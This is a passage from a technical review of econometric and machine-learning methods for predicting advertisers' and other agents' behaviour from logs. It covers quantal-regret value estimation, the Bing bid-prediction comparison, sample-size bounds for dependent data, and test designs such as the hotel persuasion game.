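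*A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2017) argues that this number is needlessly fragile, because people never optimise exactly. Its example is a game from a laboratory experiment in which a player chose between Up and Down while an opponent chose between Left and Right. Down paid the player 9 against Left and 10 against Right, while Up paid x against Left and nothing against Right. The task is to infer x from the player's choices. The player chose Up 11% of the time, and the opponent chose Left 68% of the time. Assuming equilibrium gives x = 13.7, and the whole-number value of x that gives the player the least regret is 13.

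The regret curve is lopsided, however. If x were 10, the player's regret would be 0.33, and if x were 16 it would be 1.47. A player who behaves this way is much more likely to be facing an x somewhat below 13 than one somewhat above it. The quantal-regret estimate is an average over all candidate values that gives less weight to those with more regret:

estimate = sum of v × e^(−λ × regret(v)) ÷ sum of e^(−λ × regret(v))

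With λ = 3 the estimate is 10.2, and the true x was 10. λ expresses how strongly people avoid regret. As a rule of thumb, Nisan and Noti set it to one divided by the smallest payoff difference that players would care about. They take that difference to be about 3% of a typical value.

They also tested the method on their own ad-auction experiment, in which groups of five people bid in 1,500 auctions with values the experimenters had assigned. In the generalized second-price sessions, the quantal-regret estimate was within 6 units of the true value for 82% of bidders, compared with 57% for the least-regret estimate and 48% and 42% for two equilibrium methods. Some of the gain may come from shrinkage towards the middle of the candidate range, since a λ of zero returns the average candidate whatever the agent did. But the advantage held over a wide range of λ, so it cannot be due only to shrinkage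 at one lucky setting.

People's regret does not go to zero. In Nisan and Noti's earlier *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016), which used the same auction experiment, bidders improved with time but still lost 10% to 20% overall against the best fixed bid. Bidders with low values did worst.

Economists also still infer values from equilibrium. *Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information* (2026) uses equilibrium conditions to place each advertiser's value in an interval, after adjusting for bids that violate the conditions. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) studies an auction in which bidding one's true value is optimal under the paper's assumptions, so it estimates each advertiser's value by averaging their bids. This is much easier, but it would be wrong for the standard search auction, where advertisers have reason to bid below their value.

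#### From a value to a forecast

Agents with the same value v can learn in different ways, so v alone is not enough to predict a bid. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) predicts an agent's choices without specifying a learning rule. The agent chooses among k options with known, changing costs and fixed average rewards that only the agent sees. In each round, the algorithm considers all the reward values consistent with the agent's past choices and a limit on its regret, and predicts the option that is best for the largest share of them. Each wrong prediction rules out some values. For example, if an agent without regret takes the top position when it costs 1.00 more than the next, the top position's reward must be at least 1.00 higher.

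Alaei and colleagues prove that the predicted choices have a total regret of at most a constant times k⁴(f(T) + 1) log T, where k is the number of options and f(T) bounds the agent's own regret over T rounds. With ten options, k⁴ is already 10,000, so the result is mainly a proof of principle. It bounds the payoff lost by following the predictions but not, in general, the number of wrong predictions, because nobody can predict how an agent chooses between two equally good options.

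Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, do specify the learning rule. They estimate v by quantal regret and assume that the advertiser then moves its bid in whichever direction would have raised its last payoff:

next bid = bid + η × slope of uₜ at the bid

This is online gradient descent, or strictly ascent, because the agent moves towards a higher payoff. The step size η sets how far the bid moves for a given slope.

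Suppose an advertiser with a value per click of v = 3.00 and a step size of η = 2 currently bids 1.00. At bid b, its click probability is 0.2b ÷ (1 + b) and its cost per click is 0.8b. At the current bid, the click probability is 0.10 and rises at a rate of 0.05 per dollar of bid. Each click earns 3.00 − 0.80 = 2.20, so the extra clicks are worth 0.05 × 2.20 = 0.11 per dollar of bid. Raising the bid also makes existing clicks more expensive, which costs 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 per dollar of bid. The slope of expected profit is therefore 0.11 − 0.08 = 0.03, and the next bid is 1.00 + 2 × 0.03 = 1.06. A best-responding advertiser would move straight to 1.18, where the slope is zero.

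If stronger rivals arrive and the click probability becomes 0.2b ÷ (2 + b), the same calculation gives a slope of about 0.044 and a next bid of 1.09. Repeated steps lead towards 1.39 instead of 1.18. The forecast rises even if the log contains no bid above 1.00. A model that uses only past bids cannot predict this rise.

To estimate η, Noti and Syrgkanis regress the advertiser's recorded bid changes on the slopes. If the estimate is negative because the advertiser tends to move against the slope, they drop the minus sign. This is an odd choice, because the best allowed step size for such an advertiser is zero, and a positive one fits worse than predicting no movement.

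### The Bing comparison

Noti and Syrgkanis compared these learners with machine-learning methods on two weeks of auctions for 13 high-volume keywords on Microsoft's search engine. They averaged each advertiser's bids by hour and set one keyword aside for tuning. A Microsoft system supplied the clicks and cost per click that each advertiser would have had at 12 multiples of its actual bid, and Noti and Syrgkanis fitted smooth curves through these points. The data cover several thousand bidders, all of whom were active in at least 100 hours and changed their bids in both the training and the test period, so advertisers that did not change their bids are absent.

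The machine-learning methods predicted each bid from the advertiser's previous two, except for Prophet, a Facebook forecasting tool that fits trends and daily or weekly cycles. Each method trained on the first 90% of an advertiser's hours and forecast the rest, either as a whole series or one hour at a time with the true earlier bids available. The errors below are average percentage errors, written as fractions, after Noti and Syrgkanis removed outliers. The last two columns come from a second test, in which the methods trained on night-time bids and forecast daytime bids.

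| Method | Ordinary test, whole series | Ordinary test, one hour ahead | Night to day, whole series | Night to day, one hour ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.203 | 0.106 |
| Linear regression | 0.107 | 0.080 | 0.221 | 0.104 |
| Prophet | 0.114 | 0.101 | 0.191 | 0.133 |
| Neural network | 0.117 | 0.080 | 0.226 | 0.092 |
| Gradient-descent learner | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.165 | 0.086 |
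| Best response | 0.274 | same forecasts | 0.197 | same forecasts |

In the ordinary test, the learner had no advantage. The random forest and the linear regression were significantly better at predicting a whole series, and the learner tied with the regression and the network at predicting one hour ahead. The best-response model did very badly, which suggests that bidders change their bids far less than they would if they reoptimised every hour. This agrees with what Xu and colleagues found.

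Noti and Syrgkanis offer the night-to-day test as their evidence for economic models. Over a whole series, the learner had an error of 0.165, significantly lower than every machine-learning method's. It also had the lowest error when predicting one hour ahead, but the differences from the neural network and the linear regression were not significant.

The test covered a change from night to day under the same auction rules. Noti and Syrgkanis selected 762 days, from 260 bidders, on which an advertiser's daytime bids were significantly higher than its night-time bids. On average, bids rose from about 85% of the advertiser's mean to about 115%. This selection favours any method that tends to forecast upward movement. The test is also artificial for the bid-only methods, because a platform would normally have earlier days in its log, and Prophet in particular is designed to find daily cycles.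 These data cannot show whether the learner would do as well after a change of auction format.

The methods also received different information during the test. Noti and Syrgkanis write that the whole-series task uses click and cost curves only up to the start of the test, but their notation allows curves up to the hour before each forecast. The notation must be right, because they say that the best-response model, which reacts only to the latest curves, makes identical forecasts in both tasks. The learner therefore received updated curves every hour while it predicted the daytime bids, and the bid-only methods did not. The learner's success is evidence that bids follow the economic feedback. A platform that wants to forecast a new auction would first have to predict those curves, which depend on how all the other advertisers respond.

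Noti and Syrgkanis also gave the curves to the machine-learning methods. In the ordinary test, this made no difference or slightly worsened the predictions. In the night-to-day test, the neural network went from last place to an error only slightly above the learner's. Most of the learner's lead over the network therefore came from the feedback, and a little came from assuming that advertisers minimise regret. Even that remainder may be due to the small sample. The bid-only network has about 17,000 weights, and they trained a separate one for each bidder on roughly 140 hours of data, whereas the learner has only v and η to fit. A network trained on all bidders together might have matched the learner.

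They also tried modelling advertisers as caring about visibility as well as profit. In the ordinary test, this reduced the learner's average error from 0.120 to 0.108 and improved the forecasts for 68% of bidders. They read this as strong evidence that advertisers value being seen, independently of clicks. But the printed formula adds a reward for being far from the target level of visibility, where one would expect a penalty. If that is not a misprint, the improvement may come more from the model's two extra parameters than from advertisers valuing visibility.

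### When software does the bidding

Research on ad auctions has largely moved to a different question since the Bing study in 2020. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru et al., 2024) describes how an advertiser can now give the platform a goal and some limits, for example to get as many sales as possible at no more than 20 dollars each. Software then turns these into a bid for every query, using predictions of how each ad will perform. The b,ids in the log are therefore the software's decisions, while the advertiser sets the goal, the target and the budget, and presumably revises them far less often.

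*Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) uses a standard result that the optimal bid follows a formula with a few parameters, so the bidding software only has to keep tuning those parameters. In a simple version, the bid is a multiplier times the predicted value of the ad impression, and the software lowers the multiplier if the budget is running out too fast. A platform that owns this software can find the next bid by running it, without a statistical model. It still needs a model to predict the bids of advertisers who bid by hand or through another firm's software, and to predict how people set their targets.

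Much of the prediction work now goes in the opposite direction, predicting results from bids. *Bid2X* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model on data from many kinds of advertising campaign at Alibaba. Given a campaign's record so far and a proposed bid for the next time slot, the model predicts the cost, the reward and the number of impressions won. It is a transformer, the type of neural network used in current language models. Because many bids win nothing, it predicts separately whether the result will be above zero and how large it will be. The shopping site Taobao uses the system, which raised the value of goods sold there by 4.65% in a live experiment. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) has a chapter on the same task, which it calls bid response prediction.

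The "response" in that name is the market's response to a bid, so a model of it does not predict the advertiser's next bid. It could still supply the click and cost curves that the learner in the Bing study needed, at least while rivals behave as they did in the training data.

Simulations now represent those rivals, with varying realism. *Auto-bidding in real-time auctions via Oracle Imitation Learning (OIL)* (2024) replays competitors' recorded bids and assumes they do not react, much like the older replay method for testing auctions. *AuctionNet* (2024), a simulated ad market for research, lets many bidding programs compete. Its built-in programs include simple feedback controllers, a program that imitates recorded actions, and a transformer that generates actions from past sequences. *PlatformBid* (2026) builds on AuctionNet by running many advertisers' strategies at once so that they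 respond to one another. It sets a minimum price to stop them from jointly settling on low bids.

These programs are candidate models of how rivals behave, and they have to be checked against data. *AIGB-R1* compares its simulated market with AuctionNet's dataset and reports ratios between 0.83 and 0.97 on one cost measure, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is reasonably close, but two markets can have similar average costs while their bidders react differently to a new rule. A better check would make the same change in both markets and compare how bidders react.

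Theorists have also continued to work on inferring agents' payoffs from their behaviour. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, fit payoffs by minimising the total that agents could have gained by individually changing their actions. This method is similar to least regret, and it remained accurate with noisy data in a simulated market of competing producers, where older methods failed. The basic difficulty is that the same behaviour can fit many different payoffs. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) points out that any observed equilibrium is consistent with agents who are indifferent between all outcomes. The ad models avoid this problem by assuming that the advertiser wants clicks at a fixed value each, so their estimates are only as good as that assumption. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) instead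 lets the platform offer payments that change the agents' incentives, then learn from how no-regret learners react. An ad platform could do something similar with discounts, though they would cost money and advertisers might notice the pattern.

### Which model to fit

For a platform that keeps its rules fixed and wants to predict the next hour's bids, the evidence favours a very simple model. In the Bing study, linear regression on the last two bids did as well as any other model. A platform should adopt a more elaborate model only if it predicts clearly better than both that regression and simply repeating the last bid.

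Counting suits an agent with few options and a long log, such as a worker who each day either accepts tasks or does not. It is also a good check on other models, because if a situation has occurred hundreds of times and a fitted rule differs from the raw frequencies, the rule has the wrong form. The linear rule with feedback is better for many agents with short logs, provided that the platform also estimates the width of the error and treats forecasts outside the recorded range as guesses.

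Willingness is probably the most useful part of Xu and colleagues' model, because any forecast of real advertisers has to allow for those who are not paying attention. A platform can first estimate the probability that an advertiser changes nothing, then use whichever model it prefers to predict the changes that do happen. Adding this step to the gradient-descent learner would be natural, since the Bing study left out the advertisers for whom willingness matters most.

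The case for the learner is strongest when market conditions move and the platform can compute what each advertiser would have gained from a different bid. The learner needs little data because it has only two numbers to fit per advertiser. Both have a meaning that the platform can check, for instance by estimating v in separate weeks to see whether it stays the same. With data on many advertisers, a neural network that uses the same economic feedback is a serious alternative, and it does not depend on a particular formula for what advertisers want. If the auction itself changes, the argument for a model with an explicit value per click is stronger, because the platform can recompute the payoffs under the new rules. That argument is theoretical so far, since neither Xu and colleagues nor Noti and Syrgkanis tested their forecasts across such a change.

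## How much data a fixed mechanism requires

Suppose the platform keeps its rules and the agents keep responding to feedback in the same way. A fitted model is wrong on 20% of the recorded rounds, and the platform wants to know how many rounds it must record for that figure to lie within five percentage points of the expected error. Tian and colleagues prove one theorem about this for a single model chosen in advance and another that applies to every model in a family at once. Empirical risk minimisation requires the second, because the platform picks its model after seeing the data.

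### One model

For independent rounds, the standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, the probability that the average of T losses misses its expected value by ε or more is at most

2 × e^(−2Tε²)

With ε = 0.05, this falls to 5% at T = 738, so about 740 independent rounds are enough.

Tian and colleagues use a version of the inequality that Glynn and Ormoneit proved for Markov chains in 2002. It has a condition: after some number of rounds N₀, the probability of being in any given state must be at least λ times its probability under a fixed comparison distribution, wherever the chain started. One can picture this as the chain having a chance λ, in every N₀ rounds, of forgetting its past and drawing a new state from the comparison distribution. The grouped chain, whose states combine feedback, behaviour and next behaviour, meets the condition because after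 enough rounds it can get from any state to any other. If it has Z states and the least likely move over N₀ rounds has probability δ, a uniform comparison distribution gives λ = Zδ. With B as the largest possible loss, the theorem is that a gap of ε or more between training error and expected error has probability at most

2 × e^(−λ²(Tε − 2BN₀/λ)² ÷ (2TB²N₀²))

provided that T is greater than 2BN₀/(λε). The term 2BN₀/λ matters little in a long log. The number of rounds required then grows with the square of N₀/λ, so a small λ is very expensive.

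### A family of models

A model may have the lowest training error partly by luck, so the second theorem bounds the largest gap between training error and expected error across the whole family of models. The proof uses blocking and covering numbers.

Blocking deals with the dependence between rounds by cutting the log into 2τ consecutive blocks of m rounds each and setting every other block aside. The remaining τ blocks are m rounds apart, so they are nearly independent if dependence fades within m rounds. A mixing coefficient, β(m), measures how much dependence remains after m rounds. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) credits Yu with introducing this method into learning theory in 1994.

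Covering numbers deal with the size of the family, which may be infinite. Many of its models make almost the same forecasts, so it is enough to control a finite set of representatives. The covering number 𝒩 is the number of representatives needed for every model's loss to be within ε/16 of some representative's loss in every round. The theorem states that the probability of a gap of ε or more for any model in the family is at most

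16 × 𝒩 × e^(−ε²τ/(128B²)) + 2τβ(m), where T = 2τm

The exponential shrinks with the number of blocks, not the number of rounds. The last term accounts for the error from treating the blocks as independent. Making the blocks longer reduces β(m) but also reduces the number of blocks. For most ordinary families, 𝒩 grows no faster than a power of T, so the exponential eventually shrinks faster than 𝒩 grows, and the whole bound goes to zero. Once every gap is below ε, the model with the lowest training error has an expected error within 2ε of the best in the family. This supplies the missing theoretical justification for empirical risk minimisation.

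Tian and colleagues work out the block length only for algebraic mixing, where β(m) falls like a power of m. The blocks must then become much longer as the number of rounds, T, grows. In one typical case, a million rounds provide 500 usable blocks of 1,000 rounds each. Assuming algebraic mixing is far too pessimistic for their own model, because a finite chain that can reach every state and has no fixed cycle approaches its stationary distribution exponentially fast (Karagulyan and Alquier, 2025, *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*). The block length then only has to grow like the logarithm of T. In the Low/High example, blocks of 13 rounds are long enough, so a million rounds provide about 38,000 usable blocks.

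### The numbers for one advertiser

The grouped chain for the Low/High advertiser has eight states and takes two rounds to get from any state to any other, so N₀ = 2. In the least likely two-round move, the advertiser drops from High to Low with probability 0.31, then gets many clicks and raises its bid anyway with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. This makes δ = 0.31 × 0.03 = 0.0093 and λ = 8 × 0.0093 = 0.074. For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, the single-model theorem requires about 2.1 million rounds.

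Most of this comes from the uniform comparison distribution, under which the rarest move determines λ for all eight states. One can instead add up the smallest two-round probability of reaching each state. The four states in which the advertiser bids Low contribute 0.31 and the four in which it bids High contribute 0.45, so λ = 0.76. The same inequality then requires about 21,000 rounds. Subtracting one half from every loss halves B without changing the gap, which reduces the requirement to 5,200 rounds.

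A better inequality reduces the required number of rounds further. *Hoeffding's lemma for general Markov chains and its applications to statistical learning* (Fan, Jiang and Sun, 2018) showed that dependence multiplies this number by at most (1 + r)/(1 − r), where r measures how strongly one state predicts the next. *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains* (Kachaiev, 2026) gives a shorter proof and explains why no smaller factor would hold for all chains. For the chain of bids, r is the correlation between successive bids, 0.24, so the factor is about 1.6. The correlation inflates the variance of the average bid by the same factor. Estimating the share of High bids to within five percentage points therefore takes about 1,200 rounds.

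The inequality does not apply directly to a model's loss, because the loss depends on the grouped state, and consecutive grouped states share a bid and have r equal to 1. Applying the inequality separately to the odd and even rounds and combining the results solves this but introduces a factor of two. About 2,400 rounds are then enough for any single model.

The family in this example has only 16 forecasters, because each one predicts Low or High in each of four situations, defined by the last bid and the clicks. The table gives the number of rounds needed for an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence. Except in the second row, the figures for 16 models come from adding up the failure probabilities of the individual models.

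| Method | One model | All 16 models |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, if rounds were independent | 740 | 1,300 |
| The 2014 theorems with their own constants | 2.1 million | 12 million |
| Single-model theorem, better comparison distribution | 21,000 | 36,000 |
| The same, with losses centred on zero | 5,200 | 9,100 |
| Sharp inequality on odd and even rounds | 2,400 | 4,200 |

If each round lasts an hour, 12 million rounds take almost 1,400 years and 4,200 take less than six months. The theorems show that the platform can learn from dependent logs, but their constants are useless for deciding how much data to collect.

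Fewer than 2,400 rounds can be enough. A forecaster that always predicts the more likely next bid, given the last bid and the clicks, is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31 after a Low bid and 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.31 after a High bid. The chance of an error is the same whatever came before, so the errors are independent even though the bids are not, and 740 rounds are enough. The two probabilities are equal only because of the numbers invented for this example. But in general, the amount of data needed to measure a model's error depends on how correlated its errors are, and they may be much less correlated than the behaviour.

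This matters for real advertisers, who change their bids far less often than the one in the example. Suppose an advertiser keeps its bid with probability 0.99 each hour and otherwise draws a new one from its long-run distribution. Then r = 0.99 and the factor is 199, so estimating its long-run share of High bids to within five points takes about 147,000 hours, or 17 years. But if we forecast that the advertiser will repeat its last bid, the errors are almost uncorrelated, and a month of data is enough to measure the forecast's error rate.

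### More agents

With N advertisers of this kind, the grouped chain has 8ᴺ states, which is 512 for three advertisers and over a billion for ten. If the advertisers do not compete with one another, λ is 0.074ᴺ, and the single-model theorem requires about 70 billion rounds for three of them. The better comparison distribution gives a λ of 0.76ᴺ, which requires about 62,000 rounds for three advertisers and 2.9 million for ten. The sharp inequality requires 2,400 rounds for any number of advertisers, because r for a set of independent chains is the r of the slowest one. The growth in the other figures therefore comes from the method of proof. Advertisers who do compete may take longer to settle as their number grows, so the number of rounds they require may also grow.

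More agents have a real cost if the platform wants to learn their joint behaviour. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Ergodic Markov Chain Kernel over Discrete State Space*, show that learning a chain's whole transition table to accuracy ε takes on the order of

number of states ÷ (ε² × long-run share of the rarest state)

rounds, plus a term for slow mixing that does not grow as the accuracy improves. For the bids of one Low/High advertiser and ε = 0.05, this expression is about 2,000. For the joint bids of ten such advertisers, it is about 3 billion, because there are 1,024 combinations and all ten bid Low together in only about one round in 8,000. Mixing is equally fast in both cases. This is another reason to fit a separate table for each advertiser.

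Long memory increases the data required, as adding agents does. *Learning Finite-Memory Binary Sources* (2026) studies processes with two possible values in which the next value depends on the last d. The data needed to learn the full table of probabilities, with one entry for each possible history, grows exponentially with d, even when the process mixes quickly. For logs of realistic length, checking the whole table becomes infeasible when d is above about 16 to 20. If a platform suspects that its advertisers react to each of the past 24 hours, it therefore has to summarise that history, for instance by the budget spent so far.

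### Measuring dependence from the log

All the calculations above use the advertiser's true response table, which a real platform does not have. Several recent papers replace the unknown measure of dependence with a quantity the platform can compute from its log.

Banerjee and Alquier (2026) do this in *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* by cutting the log at moments when the process starts afresh. For example, what the Low/High advertiser does after bidding High does not depend on what happened before, so the stretches between High bids are independent cycles, with an average length of 1.7 rounds. They prove that n rounds with an average cycle length of m are equivalent to about n/m independent observations, and that in the worst case no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Their bound uses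 the observed cycle lengths. The only remaining unknown is the contribution of very long cycles, which is negligible if such cycles are exponentially rare.

For a single model in the Low/High example, this bound requires about 75,000 rounds, roughly 30 times as many as the sharp inequality, but the platform needs almost no prior knowledge of the advertiser. The method is less suited to many agents. Ten independent advertisers all bid High in the same round only about once in 190 rounds, so a log of 1,000 rounds would contain about five cycles. More sophisticated definitions of a fresh start can shorten the cycles, but the platform must be able to identify these fresh starts in its log.

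Karagulyan and Alquier instead estimate the pseudo-spectral gap, a number between 0 and 1 that is larger for chains that mix faster. The effective sample size is the number of rounds multiplied by this gap. For the grouped Low/High chain the gap is 0.47, and their bound for all 16 forecasters requires about 44,000 rounds if the gap is known. They tested the version with an estimated gap on simulated chains with 4 to 100 states and up to 10,000 rounds. In the longer logs, it was about as tight as the version with the true gap, except for chains that mixed very slowly, which are the ones where a platform most needs a warning.

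Both methods can handle longer memory with a larger state, but some agents may respond to their entire past. *Empirical concentration for chains with infinite memory* (Alquier and Doukhan, 2026) adds up how much changing each past round could alter the next action's probabilities. If the total is below 1, averages still converge, and the required number of rounds grows by a factor of 1/(1 − total)². The total is 0.24 for the Low/High advertiser's bids, which gives about 1,300 rounds for its average bid, close to the sharp inequality's 1,200. For the advertiser that keeps its bid 99% of the time, the total is 0.99 and the factor is 10,000 instead of 199, so the bound is very loose for agents who rarely change their action.

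Alquier and Doukhan show how to estimate the total from a single log, provided every action remains possible after every history. But their guarantee holds only once the log exceeds a certain length, which depends on unknown properties of the process. A platform therefore cannot use the guarantee to decide whether its log is long enough.

### When dependence costs little

The forecaster with independent errors is an example of a more general result. In *Learning with little mixing*, Ziemann and Tu (2022) study a model fitted by least squares, where each outcome is a fixed function of the inputs plus noise that has mean zero given the past. They prove that, after an initial period, the model's error falls as fast as it would with independent data. Slow mixing lengthens this initial period but does not reduce the effective sample size afterwards.

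The result has two main conditions. The family must contain the true function, and no model in it may differ from the truth only in extremely rare situations. Any finite chain that can reach all its states and has no fixed cycle meets the second condition, but the initial period grows as the rarest situation becomes rarer.

Some agent data meets these conditions when the outcome is an advertiser's next bid. If the response table stays fixed, the noise averages zero by definition. A family of full tables always contains the true average response, but the linear rule of He and colleagues probably does not. In the Low/High example, the rarest situation, a Low bid with many clicks, makes up 12% of rounds. By a rough calculation from the main theorem, the initial period lasts about 10,000 rounds, so even here the result is better evidence about the long run than about a log of a few months. In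 a joint model of ten such advertisers, the rarest situation would occur less than once in a billion rounds. The theorem concerns squared error, so it applies to forecasts of the average next bid but not to the share of wrong forecasts or the likelihood of the log.

Behaviour models are simplifications, so the hardest requirement to accept is that the family of models contain the true one. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement for convex families, such as linear rules, which contain every weighted average of their members. After the initial period, dependence then matters only through the actual variance of the errors, including any correlation between rounds.

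Ziemann and colleagues also explain why the older blocking proofs waste so much data. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of a block's total loss, so it allows for every round in a block being identical. With blocks of 13 rounds, it divides the effective sample size by 13 even if the rounds are independent. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance of the block's total, which is much smaller when the rounds are only weakly related. Their theorem still requires a stationary process, which excludes agents who are learning and markets that advertisers are steadily leaving.

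A platform with many separate logs may not need the process to settle. Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, study maximum likelihood on many independent sequences. Under technical conditions, the parameter estimates become more accurate as the total number of rounds across all sequences grows, even if none of the sequences mixes. Advertisers in the same auction do not provide independent sequences, because they affect one another's clicks. The small markets that Google uses for its pricing experiments come closer to being independent. The result also requires that the model family contain the true model and that the same parameters govern every sequence, so the platform would have to model the differences between advertisers explicitly.

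To decide how much data to collect, a platform can measure the correlation between its model's errors. It can average the hourly losses over each day or week of a period it did not use for fitting, and compare the variance of those averages with the variance that independent errors would produce. If the variance is twice as large, the platform should plan for about 1,500 rounds instead of 740 to measure one model's error to within five points. It should also count how often each important situation occurs in the log, since a low average error can hide bad forecasts in situations that are rare in the log.

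## Testing predictions in situations absent from the training data

A platform can use a long log to measure a model's error precisely, but only for rounds like those in the log. To find out how the model will do in a new situation, the platform has to hold back test data that differ from the training data in the same way the new situation does.

### What to hold back

Machine learning practitioners usually shuffle the rows of the data and set aside, say, a fifth of them for testing. With a behaviour log, this leaks information from the test set into the training data. Suppose an advertiser picks a new bid every Monday and keeps it all week, and the date is one of the model's inputs. After a random split, the training data contain most hours of every week, so the model can predict nearly every test row by memorising each week's bid, without learning anything about next Monday's bid.

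Removing the date helps but may not be enough. Advertisers in the same auction have the same busy and quiet hours, so an unusual number of impressions can identify the hour, and other advertisers' training rows then show how advertisers behaved in that hour. Each bid the model has to predict is also an input in the next row, which is probably in the training data. A large neural network can exploit these clues, while a linear regression on the last two bids hardly can, so a platform that compares the two on a random split may choose the wrong model.

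The remedy is to keep whole periods, agents, counterparts or sets of rules out of the training data and test the predictions on them. A counterpart is anyone the agent deals with or competes against, such as a rival advertiser.

| Held back | Question that the test answers | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Later rounds | How will these advertisers bid next month? | Advertisers, rivals and rules |
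| New agents | How will an advertiser without a history bid? | Rivals and rules |
| New counterparts | How will advertisers bid against rivals with other strategies? | Rules |
| New rules | How will advertisers bid in an auction the platform has never run? | Possibly the advertisers |

An off-policy test is one with new counterparts or new rules. The Bing night-to-day test kept the same advertisers and the same auction, so it was not off-policy.

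A reasonable test procedure has five steps:

1. Write down what will be new when the platform uses the model, and hold back complete units of that kind. If the forecasts will be for next month, leave a month's gap between the training and test rounds.
2. Tune the model on validation data that are new in the same way, and use the test data only once, at the end.
3. Score simple baselines, such as repeating the last action, on the same test data.
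4. Train a second copy of the model on an equal amount of data from the new situation, and test it on other data from there. The difference between the two copies is the cost of unfamiliarity. Without this comparison, a high error may only mean that the new situation is hard to predict.
5. Base the margin of error on the number of agents or rules held back. Ten thousand rounds under one new rule are still a test of one rule.

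### One step ahead or a whole series

In a one-step test, the model receives the agent's true last action before each forecast. A platform that wants to simulate the next month does not have those actions, so it must use the model's own forecasts as inputs. Even a perfect model then becomes less accurate, because later actions depend less on the last one observed. For the Low/High advertiser, a perfect model's accuracy falls from 69% one round ahead to 59% in the long run. An imperfect model also compounds its errors, since a wrongly predicted bid produces the wrong clicks, which lead to another wrong prediction.

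A model can therefore pass the one-step test and be useless for simulation. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two options. One option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swap halfway through. People switch options several rounds after the swap. A model that nearly always repeats the player's last choice predicts most choices correctly, because people rarely switch. When it simulates a player on its own, however, it keeps choosing the same option long after the other has become the better one.

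### The hotel game

*Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2023) tests predictions about new people who face new counterparts. In the paper's phone game, a scripted travel agent, called the expert, recommends one hotel in each of ten rounds. The expert has seven scored Booking.com reviews of the hotel and sends the player the text of one. The player then books the hotel or stays at home, and earns a point for booking a good hotel or avoiding a bad one. A hotel counts as good if its review scores average at least 8. The player must reach a target of 8 to 10 points to move on to the next expert, and can replay until they reach it.

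Each expert follows a simple script. One always sends the best review. Another sends the best review if the hotel is good and the worst if it is bad. A third takes into account whether the player booked the previous hotel.

The data are 87,204 decisions by the 245 players who beat all six of their experts. Of these players, 210 faced one set of six experts and 35 faced a different set. Shapira and colleagues trained models on the first group and predicted the second group's decisions one at a time, given the earlier rounds.

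| Model | Accuracy, trained on real players | Accuracy with simulated players added |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (network that reads a sequence step by step) | 82.6% | 83.6% |
| Mamba (newer sequence model) | 82.6% | 83.7% |
| Transformer | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| Boosted decision trees | 81.8% | 82.9% |
| Plain neural network | 80.9% | 82.5% |
| Most common past response to the same review | 77.4% | not applicable |

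The baseline in the last row ignores the expert and the player's history. It works because the same 1,068 hotels appear in both groups. Most of the models' accuracy may therefore come from data on how people react to particular reviews. A test that also used new hotels would probably be harder.

To measure how much accuracy falls when the experts are unfamiliar, the researchers trained the LSTM on 34 players at a time. It predicted the second group's decisions with 81.8% accuracy after training on others from that group, and with 80.2% after training on players from the first, who faced different experts. The difference of 1.6 percentage points may be partly due to the players, since the second group joined the game later. Training on all 210 players in the first group raised accuracy to 82.6%, so in this game the additional data more than made up for the experts being unfamiliar. That might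 not hold if the two sets of experts were less alike, since all twelve choose between the best, the middle and the worst review by asking at most two yes-or-no questions.

#### Simulated players

The simulated players choose at random between three rules, each with a starting probability of one third. Under the "trustful" rule, a player books the hotel if the expert's recent reviews matched the hotels' true quality. Under the "language-based" rule, the player books it if a language model scores the review at 8 or more. Under the third rule, the player decides at random. After every round, these probabilities shrink slightly on average, and the probability they lose goes to an "oracle" rule, under which the player makes the right choice. At the settings the researchers selected, the oracle's probability reaches about 4% after ten rounds. The simulated players therefore improve against any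 expert, although the simulation includes no theory of how they learn.

Adding simulated players raised every model's accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 points. An LSTM trained only on simulated players reached 78.6%, barely above the baseline, so they could not replace real players. In a separate comparison, adding one simulated player per real player gave roughly 30% of the improvement that doubling the number of real players would bring, at almost no cost.

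Shapira and colleagues trained 15 copies of the LSTM from different random starting points and called a decision hard if the copies disagreed on it. The paper's headline result is that simulated data raised accuracy on these decisions, 15% of the total, from 53.7% to 60.8%. This accounts for essentially all of the one-point overall gain. The size of the improvement partly reflects how they chose the cases, because a model is bound to score badly where its copies disagree. Even the baseline got 56.1% of these decisions right. On the decisions that were hard for the improved LSTM, the gain was 4.3 points. The paper's margin of error for overall accuracy, about 0.1 points, covers only the random starting points, not how much the result would change with 35 other players or six other experts.

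When the researchers stopped the simulated players from learning over time, by fixing the oracle's probability at zero, the simulated data made no difference to accuracy. A plausible explanation is that real players improve with practice whatever the expert's script, but a model trained on six experts can fit this improvement as if it were a reaction to those six. Simulated players improve in the same way against experts drawn from all 1,179 possible scripts. A simulation with only the oracle produced only 29% of the full gain, and adding either the trustful or the language-based rule raised this to about 71%.

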